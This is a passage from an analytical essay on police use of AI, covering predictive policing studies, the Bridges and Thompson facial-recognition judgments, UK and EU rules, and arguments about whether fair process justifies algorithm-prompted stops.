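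Oakland's police never used PredPol's software, which made forecasts from the type, place and time of crimes and used no personal information. That safeguard prevents a forecast from relying directly on race, but it does not help if the places in the records already reflect where police chose to look. PredPol gave much the same reason for not forecasting drug crimes.

### What happened when police used the forecasts

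Evidence of the loop from actual police forces is weaker than the mathematics. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler (2018) compared arrests in Los Angeles on days when officers patrolled places chosen by an algorithm with arrests on days when they patrolled places chosen by human analysts. They found no significant difference in the racial mix of the people arrested. Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol, but the study's random assignment of days is a strong design. It tests whether the algorithm is more biased than the analysts, but not whether both are biased in the same way because they work from the same records.

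Journalists could study more places after PredPol left millions of forecasts on an unsecured server. Aaron Sankin and colleagues at The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million of them in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). Across 38 police departments, the software tended to make fewer forecasts for whiter and richer neighbourhoods. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, the arrest rate in a forecast area was about the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime there that day. The forecasts were uneven, as Lum and Isaac would expect, but they did not visibly lead to more arrests, which the feedback loop requires.

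In 2023 The Markup examined 23,631 crime forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched the type, place and time of a reported crime. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, since a police captain said the department had hardly used the software. If so, the forecasts could not have created a feedback loop, but the city's spending on them was not justified.

In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general reviewed PredPol in 2019 and could not tell whether it had reduced crime, partly because the department's records of how long officers spent in the forecast areas were unreliable. The following year the department dropped the software, which it had used for almost a decade, and cited its budget as the reason.

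### Two forces that stopped

West Midlands Police, in England, set up a committee in 2019 to advise on its data projects. Its members, from outside the force, included lawyers, academics and community representatives, and the force published their minutes. One project was a Home Office-funded model meant to predict who would commit their first serious violent offence with a gun or knife. In 2020 the developers told the committee about a coding error in the model's training data. Matt Burgess of *Wired* reported from the published papers that the developers had expected accuracy of up to 75%, but that it was below 20% after they corrected the error. The committee refused to support further work on the model as it stood, and the police never used it.

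The developers, not the committee, found the error by checking their own work. But they had to report it to a committee that could ask them difficult questions and whose papers were public, and they had to do so before any officer had acted on a prediction. The committee could only give advice, so a chief constable could still have gone ahead, but the figure would already have been public.

According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), Essex Police paused live facial recognition, which it was already using on the streets, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The force did this before the ICO's audit. The prospect of an audit may have prompted it to look more closely, in which case the audit helped even though it didn't find the problems itself.

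### What found the faults

In each of these cases, the people who found the fault had compared the system's output with something from outside it.

| System | Safeguard in place | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|
| UK face searches | Two human reviewers | Laboratory searches with known answers |
| VioGén | Officers could raise the score | Records of later attacks and killings |
| Chicago's list | Warnings and offers of help | RAND's comparison with similar people |
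| Area forecasts | No personal data | Health survey and crime reports |
| West Midlands model | Outside committee, before use | Developers' check of their own data |
| Essex live face matching | Not described by the ICO | The force's own checks |

Human review, privacy assessments, training and the removal of personal data may all have prevented some harm, but in these cases none of them revealed how often a system was wrong or about whom. Governance audits checked only whether a force had the safeguards it was supposed to have, and the ICO was open about that limit. Problems arose when people treated these audits as evidence about the software.

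This selection also includes only cases that became public. A review that stopped a bad system before anyone bought it would leave little trace, so formal safeguards may work better than these cases suggest. The selection also leaves out forces that never test their software.

Measuring the faults did not by itself correct them. British police chiefs had the laboratory's findings when they went back to the lower threshold, and Chicago had RAND's evaluation for three years before it gave up its list. The West Midlands case differed because outsiders saw the numbers while the police could still easily abandon the model. Once officers rely on a system for leads, they notice the loss every day if they give it up, while the people it wrongly identifies are scattered and often don't know that software picked them out.

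## What process does the law require before police rely on AI?

The committee that advised West Midlands Police could only recommend that the force drop a model, whereas judges can rule that police are using a system unlawfully and legislators can ban it. But most of the law on police AI is about process. It covers who may approve a system, what they must consider first and how much freedom officers have in using it. Little of it concerns how often the system may be wrong. Britain's two main court cases on live facial recognition, in 2020 and 2026, were both decided on questions of process.

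### Ed Bridges and South Wales Police

South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist, nobody stopped him, and the software deleted images of people who were not on one almost immediately. No statute dealt with the technology, so he relied on general laws about privacy, data protection and equality. He lost in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds of appeal in 2020, according to the Court of Appeal's press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020).

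Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. The police may interfere with it only if the interference is "in accordance with the law" and proportionate. The first condition requires published rules clear enough that the interference doesn't depend on what an individual officer wants. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's rules left officers too much discretion over who could go on a watchlist and where facial recognition cameras could go. Besides suspects and people wanted by the courts, the watchlist could include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could be almost anyone. The rules gave no criteria for choosing where to use the cameras.

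Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges weighed the possible benefits of the cameras against their effect on him. They thought this effect was negligible, and that scanning many other people did not make it weightier. This reasoning makes it hard for any passer-by to show that a large deployment is disproportionate, since the effect on each person is very small.

The other two successful grounds concerned what the force should have done beforehand. When it assessed the effect on people's data, it wrongly assumed that the cameras did not infringe Article 8. It also breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public authorities to consider whether their policies might have a discriminatory effect. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. It had no access to the manufacturer's information and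 had done no proper testing, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police PSED reflections* (Goulding, 2021). Goulding worked for Liberty, the organisation that supported Bridges.

The lower court had excused the force because nobody had suggested in April 2017 that the software might be biased. The appeal judges thought this misunderstood the duty, which is meant to make authorities look for problems they have not noticed. They said there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force had still broken the law by failing to check. A passer-by in Cardiff could hardly have tested the software himself, and Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, see the ruling as guidance on whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm.

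The equality duty, however, lets an authority decide how much weight to give the effects once it has considered them rigorously. When police chiefs went back to the lower threshold for retrospective searches in 2024, they already knew the software was biased. A court applying the duty would ask how seriously they had weighed the bias against the lost leads, and it might accept their choice. The Equality Act also forbids discrimination itself, but somebody has to bring a claim, and people whom a search wrongly lists seldom know that it has.

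### Shaun Thompson and his brother

Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe how, near London Bridge station on 23 February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras matched his face to a picture of his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. The match led officers to Thompson, the person his brother was accused of seriously injuring.

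The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone and they checked police records about his brother. *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, a post by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supported him, says that the stop lasted over 20 minutes and that officers also inspected him for scars and tattoos.

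Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the group's director, who had stayed away from a protest at the King's coronation because the police planned to use the cameras there. The police asked to pause the case while they reviewed their policy, and admitted that parts of it were unclear and could seem more permissive than they intended. They published a new policy in September 2024. That December, Thompson agreed to drop his claim about the stop in return for a payment, so no court ruled on whether the stop was lawful. The April 2026 judgment covers only the 2024 policy, which replaced the one in force when officers stopped him.

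### Why the new policy passed

The 2024 policy allows the police to use the cameras only if they meet every one of a list of conditions. The main ones concern why, who and where:

| Permitted use | Who can be on the watchlist | Where the cameras can go |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots for crime or missing people | Suspects in the types of crime common there, people suspected of serious crime, people wanted by the courts, some offenders under court orders, or missing people | At the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres |
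| Protecting major events and critical infrastructure | Convicted terrorists, suspects who threaten public safety and others in listed groups | Within about 300 metres of the site, or near its transport links |
| Specific intelligence about a person | That person, if in a listed group | Where the intelligence places the person |

An officer must apply in writing for a deployment and include assessments of its effects on equality, privacy and the local community. A senior officer then decides whether the deployment is proportionate. It must be likely to achieve its purpose, no less intrusive method must be able to do so, and the benefit must justify the interference with people's rights. An alert alone does not justify an arrest or search.

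Carlo and Thompson argued that the police could still put the cameras in almost any crowded place, and objected in particular to officers using "operational experience" as well as crime data to identify hotspots. The judges replied that "operational experience" meant the force's accumulated knowledge, applied to a defined test, and not one officer's hunch. They saw the legal question as whether the rules, however broad the power they granted, prevented arbitrary decisions, meaning decisions based on "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

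The claimants also pointed out that the policy lets police use cameras in north-east London to look for a man who lives and offends in the south-west. The police conceded that some groups on the watchlist, such as people wanted by the courts, need not have any connection with the place being scanned. Holgate and Farbey answered that once a watchlist can find some people, adding other names does not intrude further on innocent passers-by. That is true of the scanning itself, but longer watchlists also cause more false matches, the kind of error that led to Thompson's complaint. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of the Metropolitan Police's software, described in the judgment, found that the false match rate was ten times as high with a watchlist of 10,000 as with one of 1,000.

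### What the court did not decide

The claimants did not argue that the cameras were disproportionate or bring a claim under the equality duty. They did say that the police might use the cameras more in areas where many people from ethnic minorities live, but the judges found the point barely developed and would not rule against the policy on that basis. So although police can cite the judgment as approval of their policy, it does not settle whether the results justify scanning millions of people or whether the burden falls fairly.

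The judges also refused to admit the evidence of Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, on how much of London the policy covers. He first estimated that the cameras could go in 85% of the city, counting hotspots and the areas around them. After the police objected that he had included back gardens and the Thames, he counted only roads and paths and got 62%. The police put the figure at 7.6%, counting only the parts of hotspots where they could actually put cameras.

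These figures measure different things, but the definition of a hotspot explains some of the gap. An area qualifies if either its crime rate or the rate at which crime is rising there is in the top quarter for its police district. Because different areas could meet each test, up to half of a district could qualify. Utley estimated that hotspots alone covered 47%, while the police said 25%. The judges thought the dispute was irrelevant because a policy's rules can be clear or arbitrary however much of the city it covers. They were right about the question before them, but coverage matters a great deal to proportionality, which nobody had asked them to decide.

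A judge would probably have to weigh figures like these from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the police used the cameras 130 times and scanned about 1.7 million people, or roughly 13,000 each time. Watchlists had about 15,500 names on average, and the cameras found about nine of those people (0.06%) per deployment.

The police reported few false alerts: none among 453 alerts in the last months of 2024, and 12 between January and early October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. They had raised the match threshold twice in July 2024, after Thompson's stop. They also told the court that tests had found no significant differences by race or sex, and the claimants did not challenge this. The judges did not say how many of the 12 people were Black, which somebody would probably have asked if the equality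 duty had been in issue.

William Page, a law lecturer writing for the blog Inforrm, lists other questions the judges left open. The police seemed to have used the same watchlist at different places, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that each list should suit its deployment. The judges agreed that this might have happened but said it concerned how officers applied the policy. They also declined to speculate about permanent cameras, although the police had already installed some in Croydon, south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the cameras scanned over 470,000 people in a six-month trial there that led to 173 arrests, and that police plan to install similar ones in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

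Thompson and Carlo said on the day of the judgment that they planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch has been raising money for the appeal. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a hearing or a decision on whether it could go ahead.

### The planned British statute

Parliament may change the law before the appeal is decided. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the Home Office announced that the government would legislate. The police would have to test such technologies independently and rigorously for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog would replace several existing ones and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using a system. A code of practice would replace local policies, like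 the one in London, with rules for every force.

Under a new rule, police could use facial recognition only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. Bridges asked the courts for a stricter version in 2019, and they held that the law did not require it. The new rule may not restrict the police much in a big city. With 15,000 names on a watchlist, an officer could honestly believe that somebody on it might walk through any busy station.

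Mandatory testing would be a bigger change, because it would turn the duty to ask about bias into a duty to measure it. But the announcement does not set a maximum error rate or specify who would choose the match threshold after the test.

William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan but wanted much more detail. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would be, who would judge whether a technology worked, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Former senior police officers and the trade body techUK supported the plan in the government's announcement. Big Brother Watch had said in April that it was glad a law was coming but alarmed that the government meant to expand the technology fivefold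 in the meantime. The government expects to put the changes in a Police Reform Bill, which it has not yet published, so forces still work under the general laws applied in Bridges.

### What the European Union forbids

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, goes further than the British cases by banning some police uses of AI. Police may not use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or a personality assessment. They may still use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. This ban covers only some risk scores for individuals. It generally doesn't cover area forecasts, because they predict places, so a model trained on skewed arrest records could still direct patrols in an EU city.

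The Act also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must pass its own law to allow these uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each one beforehand, except in emergencies. In London, a police officer gives approval, and watchlists can include suspected thieves. Theft is not on the EU's list, so a typical London hotspot deployment would be illegal in Paris or Berlin.

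Most other police uses that affect individuals, including scores for the risk of becoming a victim, count as "high-risk". The Act requires oversight of these systems by people who can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and it specifically mentions automation bias. Two people must separately check a face match before anyone acts on it, though countries may exempt the police. For most high-risk systems, anyone significantly harmed by a decision based on one can ask for an explanation of the system's role. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay the main high-risk rules, which were due to take effect that August.

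| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling alone | Applies since February 2025 |
| Limits on live facial recognition | Apply since February 2025 |
| Human oversight and double checks | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation | Unclear |

It is unclear whether the delay affects the right to an explanation. The right is in a part of the Act that the delay did not target, but it covers only systems that the delayed part defines as high-risk. Public authorities have even longer, until August 2030, to make systems already in use comply, unless they significantly change a system's design before then. Spain's VioGén could therefore operate for years before officers' habit of accepting its score becomes a legal problem under the Act.

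### Two American rules

The United States has no federal equivalent, but some states and cities have rules for particular tools. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose in a report any use of AI to write it. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are correct, and the police must keep the first AI draft. A defence lawyer can then compare the draft with the final version and the body-camera footage. This helps to catch fluent but false reports, but only if the case reaches a lawyer who has time to check.

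In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a blurred shop video. Under a 2024 settlement over the arrest, they may not arrest someone or put a person in a photo line-up on the basis of a match alone. The line-up rule matters because the software picks people who look like the thief. A witness who sees such a person among five less similar faces will quite likely choose him, and police may then treat that choice as independent confirmation of the match.

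### Lawful process and the process people notice

Judges and the public agree that officers should not act on a whim, which is close to what criminologists mean by neutrality, but they agree on less beyond that. The courts in both British cases wanted published rules that limit officers' choices. People in the experiments and surveys responded to whether someone listened to them, treated them with respect and explained the decision in their own case. The police have divided London into hexagons and scored each one for crime. That scoring helped persuade two judges that the policy was not arbitrary, but hardly anyone walking through the city knows about it.

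The courts also value process for different reasons. Goudie (2020), in *PSED*, a barrister's note on the Bridges ruling, identifies two that the judges gave: a good process tends to produce better decisions, and it makes authorities accountable to the public. Neither depends on how people feel about the process. English law recognises a third reason, the one Lind and Tyler stress, when a person is entitled to a hearing. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), a case about prisoners, the Supreme Court said that a hearing also spares people the sense of injustice they would feel if nobody heard them. But nobody gets a hearing before a camera scans them. The closest equivalent is consultation with affected groups, which the equality duty may require and which gives people a say in the policy but not in their own case.

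A stop like Thompson's could comply with the 2024 policy. The policy expects officers to approach most people the cameras flag, and face-matching software is prone to mistaking one brother for another. Officers should consider whether the match might be wrong, but they may still ask for identification if they are unsure. Thompson was able to speak, and the officers half believed him, yet he left angry and afraid that it would happen again. Judges can find that police signed every form and met every condition even when the person stopped still thinks nobody listened.

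South Wales shows the opposite failure. Police put up notices, told the public when and where they would use the cameras, and immediately deleted almost everyone's image. A courteous officer could have stopped a woman on the watchlist under the vague "intelligence" category, explained that the software had found a match, and listened to her response. She might have rated him completely fair without knowing that the force had no clear rule for putting her on the list and had never checked whether the software made more mistakes about people like her.

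A police force can therefore improve either kind of process without improving the other, and it has reason to favour whichever one is causing it trouble. After Thompson sued, the Metropolitan Police rewrote its policy, which the court would examine. A force facing angry residents would do better to train its officers. A force can do either without counting the software's errors. Of the legal duties in the two British cases, only the equality duty came close to requiring such a count, and nobody raised that duty in the case the police won.

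## Does a fair process justify an AI decision, or only make it easier to accept?

A police force can satisfy the courts, train its officers to be courteous and still stop the wrong man. A good process may make people more willing to accept the stop, but that gives the police only perceived legitimacy. Whether the process also justifies the stop depends partly on what kind of decision a stop is. The best-known way of classifying such decisions comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

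### Lotteries, trials and face matches

Rawls thought that a fair process sometimes makes the result fair, whatever it is. His example, which the legal article *Crime Stories* (2004) repeats, was a betting game that people join voluntarily, knowing the odds. Nobody can say beforehand who ought to win, so if nobody cheats, the losers have no grounds for complaint. Rawls called this pure procedural justice. A fair lottery is another example.

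A criminal trial is different, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, whatever happens in court. A jury can hear all the evidence, follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice, meaning that there is a right answer but no procedure is certain to reach it. A wrongly convicted woman can agree that her trial was fair and still say that she should not be in prison.

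A face match is like a trial in that it has a correct answer, which courtesy at the roadside can't change. The passer-by either is the person on the watchlist or isn't. But an officer can be justified in stopping an innocent person. If a witness describes a robber with a red coat and a limp, an officer who sees a limping man in a red coat around the corner has good reason to stop him. A defender of process could therefore say that a stop needs good reasons beforehand, not a correct result.

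When software prompts a stop, the strength of the reason for it depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera, five of them are on the watchlist, and the software finds four of the five. If it also flags one in every 1,000 of the others, officers will get about ten false alerts, and only 29% of alerts will be right. If it flags one in 10,000, they will get about one false alert, and 80% will be right. Officers could behave identically in both cases, but in the first they would have a much weaker reason to stop anyone the software flagged. Even someone who cares only about process can't dismiss the error rate as a matter of results, because it is part of the reason for the stop.

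Some police decisions resemble a lottery. In the Queensland trial, officers picked drivers at random for breath tests. No driver deserved a test more than another, so the choice was fair as long as it really was random. Some legal scholars have proposed choosing people at random for stops and searches too, so that young Black and Latino men would not feel targeted. An AI tool that singles people out can't be defended this way, because it picks each person for a reason, and that reason has to be good.

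Nobody can calculate the correct balance between missing a suspect and flagging an innocent person, so reasonable people could choose different match thresholds for facial recognition. Rawls thought that when several laws are all within the range that justice allows, a fair legislative process can settle which one to adopt. A public process could settle a threshold in the same way, but only within limits. At the lowest threshold in the British laboratory test, most searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a false match. Those matches would not be good grounds for suspecting anyone, even if the threshold had been approved by a vote or consultation.

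### What process adds to a right answer

Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who have written on procedural justice and the law, distinguish two views of why fair procedures matter. On the first, if a stop or a match has a right answer, process matters only as a way of reaching it. On the second, fair procedures also matter because they respect the people involved. A hearing, on this view, treats a suspect as someone who can give and understand reasons, and the police owe her that even if they already have enough evidence.

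Danaher (2016) argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* that decision-making should be judged by both its process and its results, and accepts that one sometimes has to be traded off against the other. An authority judged only by results could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it made decisions more accurate, and one judged only by process could justify decisions with clearly bad consequences because it had treated everyone with respect and let them take part.

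Process also limits power. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that people who hold power must justify what they use it for, how they use it and who gave them the right. Justifying one of these does not justify the others, which is why people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Police have power over the public, but the public regains some equality by setting rules that officers must follow and replacing those who don't. The Court of Appeal's objection that South Wales officers had too much discretion over their watchlist was about how the force used its power, so it would have stood even if everyone on the list had belonged there.

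A fair process can also expose mistakes. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Purves and Davis, 2022) mentions a New York prisoner who lost his chance of parole after someone entered wrong data about him into a risk-scoring program. He knew about the error but could not prove that it had affected his score, because the company kept its program secret. He needed more than a chance to speak, because nobody who heard him could check whether he was right.

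### A conversation between police and public

Tyler's surveys measure what the public believes about the police. Bottoms and Tankebe (2012) argue in *Beyond Procedural Justice* that this leaves out the police's half of the relationship. In their account, legitimacy is a continuing dialogue in which the police claim the right to use their power, the public accepts or disputes the claim, and the police adjust it in response. Public acceptance is therefore always conditional, and people may withdraw it if, for example, they find that officers are corrupt.

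Bottoms and Tankebe take the idea of a claim from Max Weber, but they think he was too willing to call a ruler's authority legitimate when people obeyed out of self-interest or helplessness. They want to distinguish such obedience from real consent, though they admit that researchers find it hard to tell them apart. The Americans in Nivette and van der Vegt's experiment who would obey an officer out of fear illustrate this difficulty.

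The British argument over face searches shows how such a dialogue can go wrong. Anyone who accepted the Home Office's assurance about human checks before it disclosed the bias did so without knowing the most important fact. The police also had more than one audience, as Bottoms and Tankebe would expect. Police chiefs gave way when forces complained about losing leads, but the people whose photographs were in the database did not know there was anything to complain about.

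Bottoms and Tankebe report that in prisons, fair results as well as fair process can matter a great deal to whether prisoners see staff as legitimate, because news of most incidents spreads through the whole prison. City residents seldom learn how an incident ended, and software that works out of sight makes it even harder for them to find out. If a police force published its false matches, the public would know more about results, as prisoners do, and courtesy might do less to make the force seem legitimate.

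Bottoms and Tankebe mainly treat legitimacy as social scientists do, so they do not argue that good dialogue is enough to justify police power. But dialogue in which people know what they are accepting comes closer to real consent than a high score in an opinion poll.

### Selling the stop

The case against relying on fair treatment is that police can use it to win acceptance for things they should not do. Thacher's example in *The limits of procedural justice* is Garry McCarthy, who ran Chicago's police from 2011 and summed up the theory as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it." McCarthy wanted officers to greet pedestrians respectfully and explain each step of a stop, which he called "selling" it. Recorded street stops roughly tripled in his first two years. The American Civil Liberties Union later examined a sample of Chicago's records and concluded that officers had not recorded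 a reasonable suspicion in nearly half of them.

Thacher contrasts McCarthy with Edward Flynn, Milwaukee's police chief, who also wanted more stops but told officers to prefer warnings to tickets and arrests and to minimize searches. The city's surveys had found that people's support for the police after a stop depended heavily on whether officers had ticketed or searched them. Flynn's policy was far from perfect, and the ACLU sued in 2017, alleging that the force did too little to make sure its stops were lawful. But unlike McCarthy's slogan, the policy addressed how much coercion the police should use.

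The research has the same gap between acceptance and justification. Thacher points out that in Sunshine and Tyler's surveys of New Yorkers, agreeing that police should be able to search homes for drugs or stolen goods without a judge's permission counted as support for the police. A police force that won this kind of support through courtesy would have persuaded people to give up a legal protection.

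Defenders of the theory can reply that fair process includes careful, fact-based decisions as well as politeness. If so, a force that buys face-matching software without testing it breaks the rule of neutrality, which answers part of the objection. Thacher accepts this wider definition but thinks it leaves something out. Even a perfectly accurate match doesn't settle whether police should scan a shopping street to find people who have missed a court date.

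In *Police Reform and the Dismantling of Legal Estrangement* (2017), Monica Bell looks at whole communities. She argues that many poor Black Americans are estranged from the law, meaning that they feel both subject to its force and outside its protection, and that police practices and the criminal law help make this true. A person can believe that she ought to obey officers and still see that the law does not treat people like her as full members of society, so a survey that asked only about obedience would record a favorable result despite her estrangement.

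Bell sees the theory as a partial correction to the once common police belief that Black and poor people responded only to fear and rough treatment. But she warns that a thin version of it could produce what Jeremy Bentham called "sham security", a vague feeling of having been treated justly. American courts already consider an officer's politeness when deciding whether someone freely agreed to a search, so good manners can help make a doubtful search lawful.

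Bell's argument applies closely to area forecasts. She thinks people also learn their standing in society from what police do to their relatives, friends and neighbours, so residents of a heavily patrolled area can feel excluded however considerate each officer is. If skewed records sent the patrols there, the residents are right to feel singled out, and persuading them that the process was fair would make their beliefs less accurate.

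### Reasons to trust a system nobody can read

Purves and Davis think software can damage police legitimacy even when it is fair and more accurate than people. In their account, a trustworthy police force is competent, has rules and incentives designed to make officers do what the public counts on them to do, and gives people adequate reason to believe both. Opaque software threatens the last condition because a force may be unable to show that its forecasts are free of hidden discrimination. People can then reasonably suspect discrimination even if there is none. Los Angeles officers could not have dispelled that suspicion, since one captain said the forecasts involved "a mathematical equation I know nothing about."

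Purves and Davis go further and accept that a trustworthy force could lose legitimacy simply because people do not trust it. That is true by definition if legitimacy means perceived legitimacy, but it is hard to see why unfounded suspicion should deprive a good force of its right to act. Their argument is more convincing when the public lacks good evidence that the force is trustworthy, because the force has then failed to provide it.

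Danaher is more pessimistic. If authorities gain legitimacy by getting better results, and software gets better results than people do, then authorities have a reason to hand over more decisions to it, including decisions that no human can follow. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse the better results, but doubts that people can keep a meaningful role once they accept them. A reviewer who can't understand why the software flagged someone has little basis for disagreeing with it.

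Lazar thinks the problem is more manageable, because the public does not need to understand the mathematics. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out what rules and data the authorities used, whether they treated like cases alike and who was responsible. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system told people to repay welfare benefits, often wrongly. The government had averaged people's incomes in a way it had no right to, and anyone could understand that mistake once it came out.

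For face matching, Lazar seems right. People can judge a search without knowing how the software measures a face, as long as they know the threshold, the error rates and what officers do with a match. Danaher's worry is more serious for person risk scores, because officials have more freedom in how they use them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that judges at pretrial hearings cited the scores selectively to justify harsher decisions. Publishing how the scores worked would not have revealed this, because the judges chose when to mention them.

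### Necessary, but not enough

These arguments suggest that a fair process is necessary but not sufficient to justify police power, and that how much it justifies depends on whether people can find and correct mistakes. It is necessary because being correct does not by itself give police the right to act. Officers who break into a house on a hunch and find a stolen painting still had no right to go in. It is not sufficient because a fair process can still get a stop or a match wrong.

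Mistakes matter to the position because a fair process is meant in large part to correct them. An appeal does little good if the person hearing it can't tell whether the decision was wrong, and police decisions vary widely in how easy that is to tell.

| Decision | Is there a right answer? | Can anyone find a mistake? | Can anyone put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random breath test | Not about whom to pick | Yes, by checking that the choice was random | Little to put right |
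| Fine from a phone camera | Yes | Yes, from the image | Yes, by cancelling the fine |
| Stop after a live face match | Yes | Usually, once the person proves who he is | Only in part |
| Area forecast | Yes | Only with evidence that does not depend on patrols | For future patrols, not past stops |
| Person risk score | Yes, but often nobody can learn it | Seldom for one person, sometimes for a group | Seldom |

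On this view, a driver who can contest a phone-use fine before someone who will look at the photograph has good reason to accept the system. Someone with a high risk score has much less reason, however politely an officer explains it, because if police intervene, nobody will know what he would have done otherwise. Being able to find mistakes also isn't enough if nobody looks for them. Similarly, *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) argues that when nobody routinely reviews decisions, the public needs grounds for trusting the people who make them and a real ability to act on its distrust.

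This position is hardest to defend when a secret system works better than one that officers can explain. Suppose opaque software leads police to stop 10 innocent people a month, while a fully explainable method leads them to stop 50. Insisting on the explainable method means wrongly stopping 40 more people a month for the sake of a principle. Those people might well prefer the more accurate software, just as patients do when they choose a drug that works better over one that doctors can explain.

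Lazar replies that the medical example is special because researchers can test the drug in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. All three are often missing when police use software. This answers the objection for risk scores but only partly for face matching, which laboratories can test. A suspect still has less reason to trust the police than a patient has to trust a doctor, but a public test would reduce how much he needs to trust them.

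The middle position should therefore require less. If outsiders have shown that the software is much more accurate, the police do not have to explain how it compares faces or hold a hearing before each stop to be justified in using it. They must still let outsiders check the error rates and let the people they stop challenge mistakes. The objection itself depends on outside checks, because if only the police have counted the 10 and the 50, the public cannot know whether the secret system spares 40 people.

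## How can deserved acceptance be told from undeserved acceptance?

A police force would learn very little about whether its software works by asking the people it stops whether they accept the stop, as an invented example shows. It might hope otherwise because outside checks cost money.

In a hypothetical example, AI prompts officers to make 1,000 stops, and the officers are always courteous. The software picks the right person in 900 stops and the wrong one in 100. Of the people rightly stopped, 90% accept the stop, as do 80% of those stopped by mistake. That makes 890 people, or 89%. The software then gets worse, and 400 of the next 1,000 stops are mistakes. If people react as before, 860 accept the stop, or 86%. Mistakes have quadrupled, but acceptance has fallen by only three points. A force that surveyed 400 people a year would see a change that large by chance about one year in six.

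A more useful figure is the acceptance rate for correct stops minus the rate for wrong stops, which is 10 points here. Throughout the table, 90% of people accept a correct stop. Overall acceptance equals this rate minus the gap multiplied by the share of stops that are wrong (90 − 10 × 0.4 = 86). If the gap is small, even many errors barely change overall acceptance.

| Mistaken stops per 1,000 | Overall acceptance if 80% accept a mistaken stop | Overall acceptance if 30% accept a mistaken stop |
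|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 84% |
| 400 | 86% | 66% |

To measure the gap in acceptance between correct and mistaken stops, someone has to establish which stops were wrong without relying on the software. A force that has done this also knows its error rate, and can use the gap to see whether public reaction would have warned it of the problem. The gap would be a bad target for officers, because the easiest way to widen it would be to mistreat people stopped by mistake, while apologising to them would probably narrow it by making them more willing to accept the stop. Some acceptance of mistaken stops is also reasonable, since officers can have good grounds for stopping an innocent person.

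Even a man who knows his own stop was a mistake doesn't know about the other 399. To find out whether his acceptance is undeserved, the police force would have to tell him the error rate and ask him again.

### Software that grades courtesy

Police forces can also have software judge how officers behave. Supervisors and outsiders review 5% or less of body-camera footage, but several companies sell programs that review all of it. One program, Truleo, transcribes the audio and labels words and phrases. For Truleo to rate an encounter "highly professional", the officer must say at least 25 words before taking any official action, and must not use or threaten force or use impolite language (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025, *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?*).

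The rule does not cover why the officer made the stop. He could meet it by saying, "Good evening, sir, thank you for stopping. I'm Officer Lee with the city police, and I'd like to ask you a few questions about where you're going tonight." Those 28 words include no reason for the stop. If a force compared the scores of its lawful and unlawful stops, it might find no gap.

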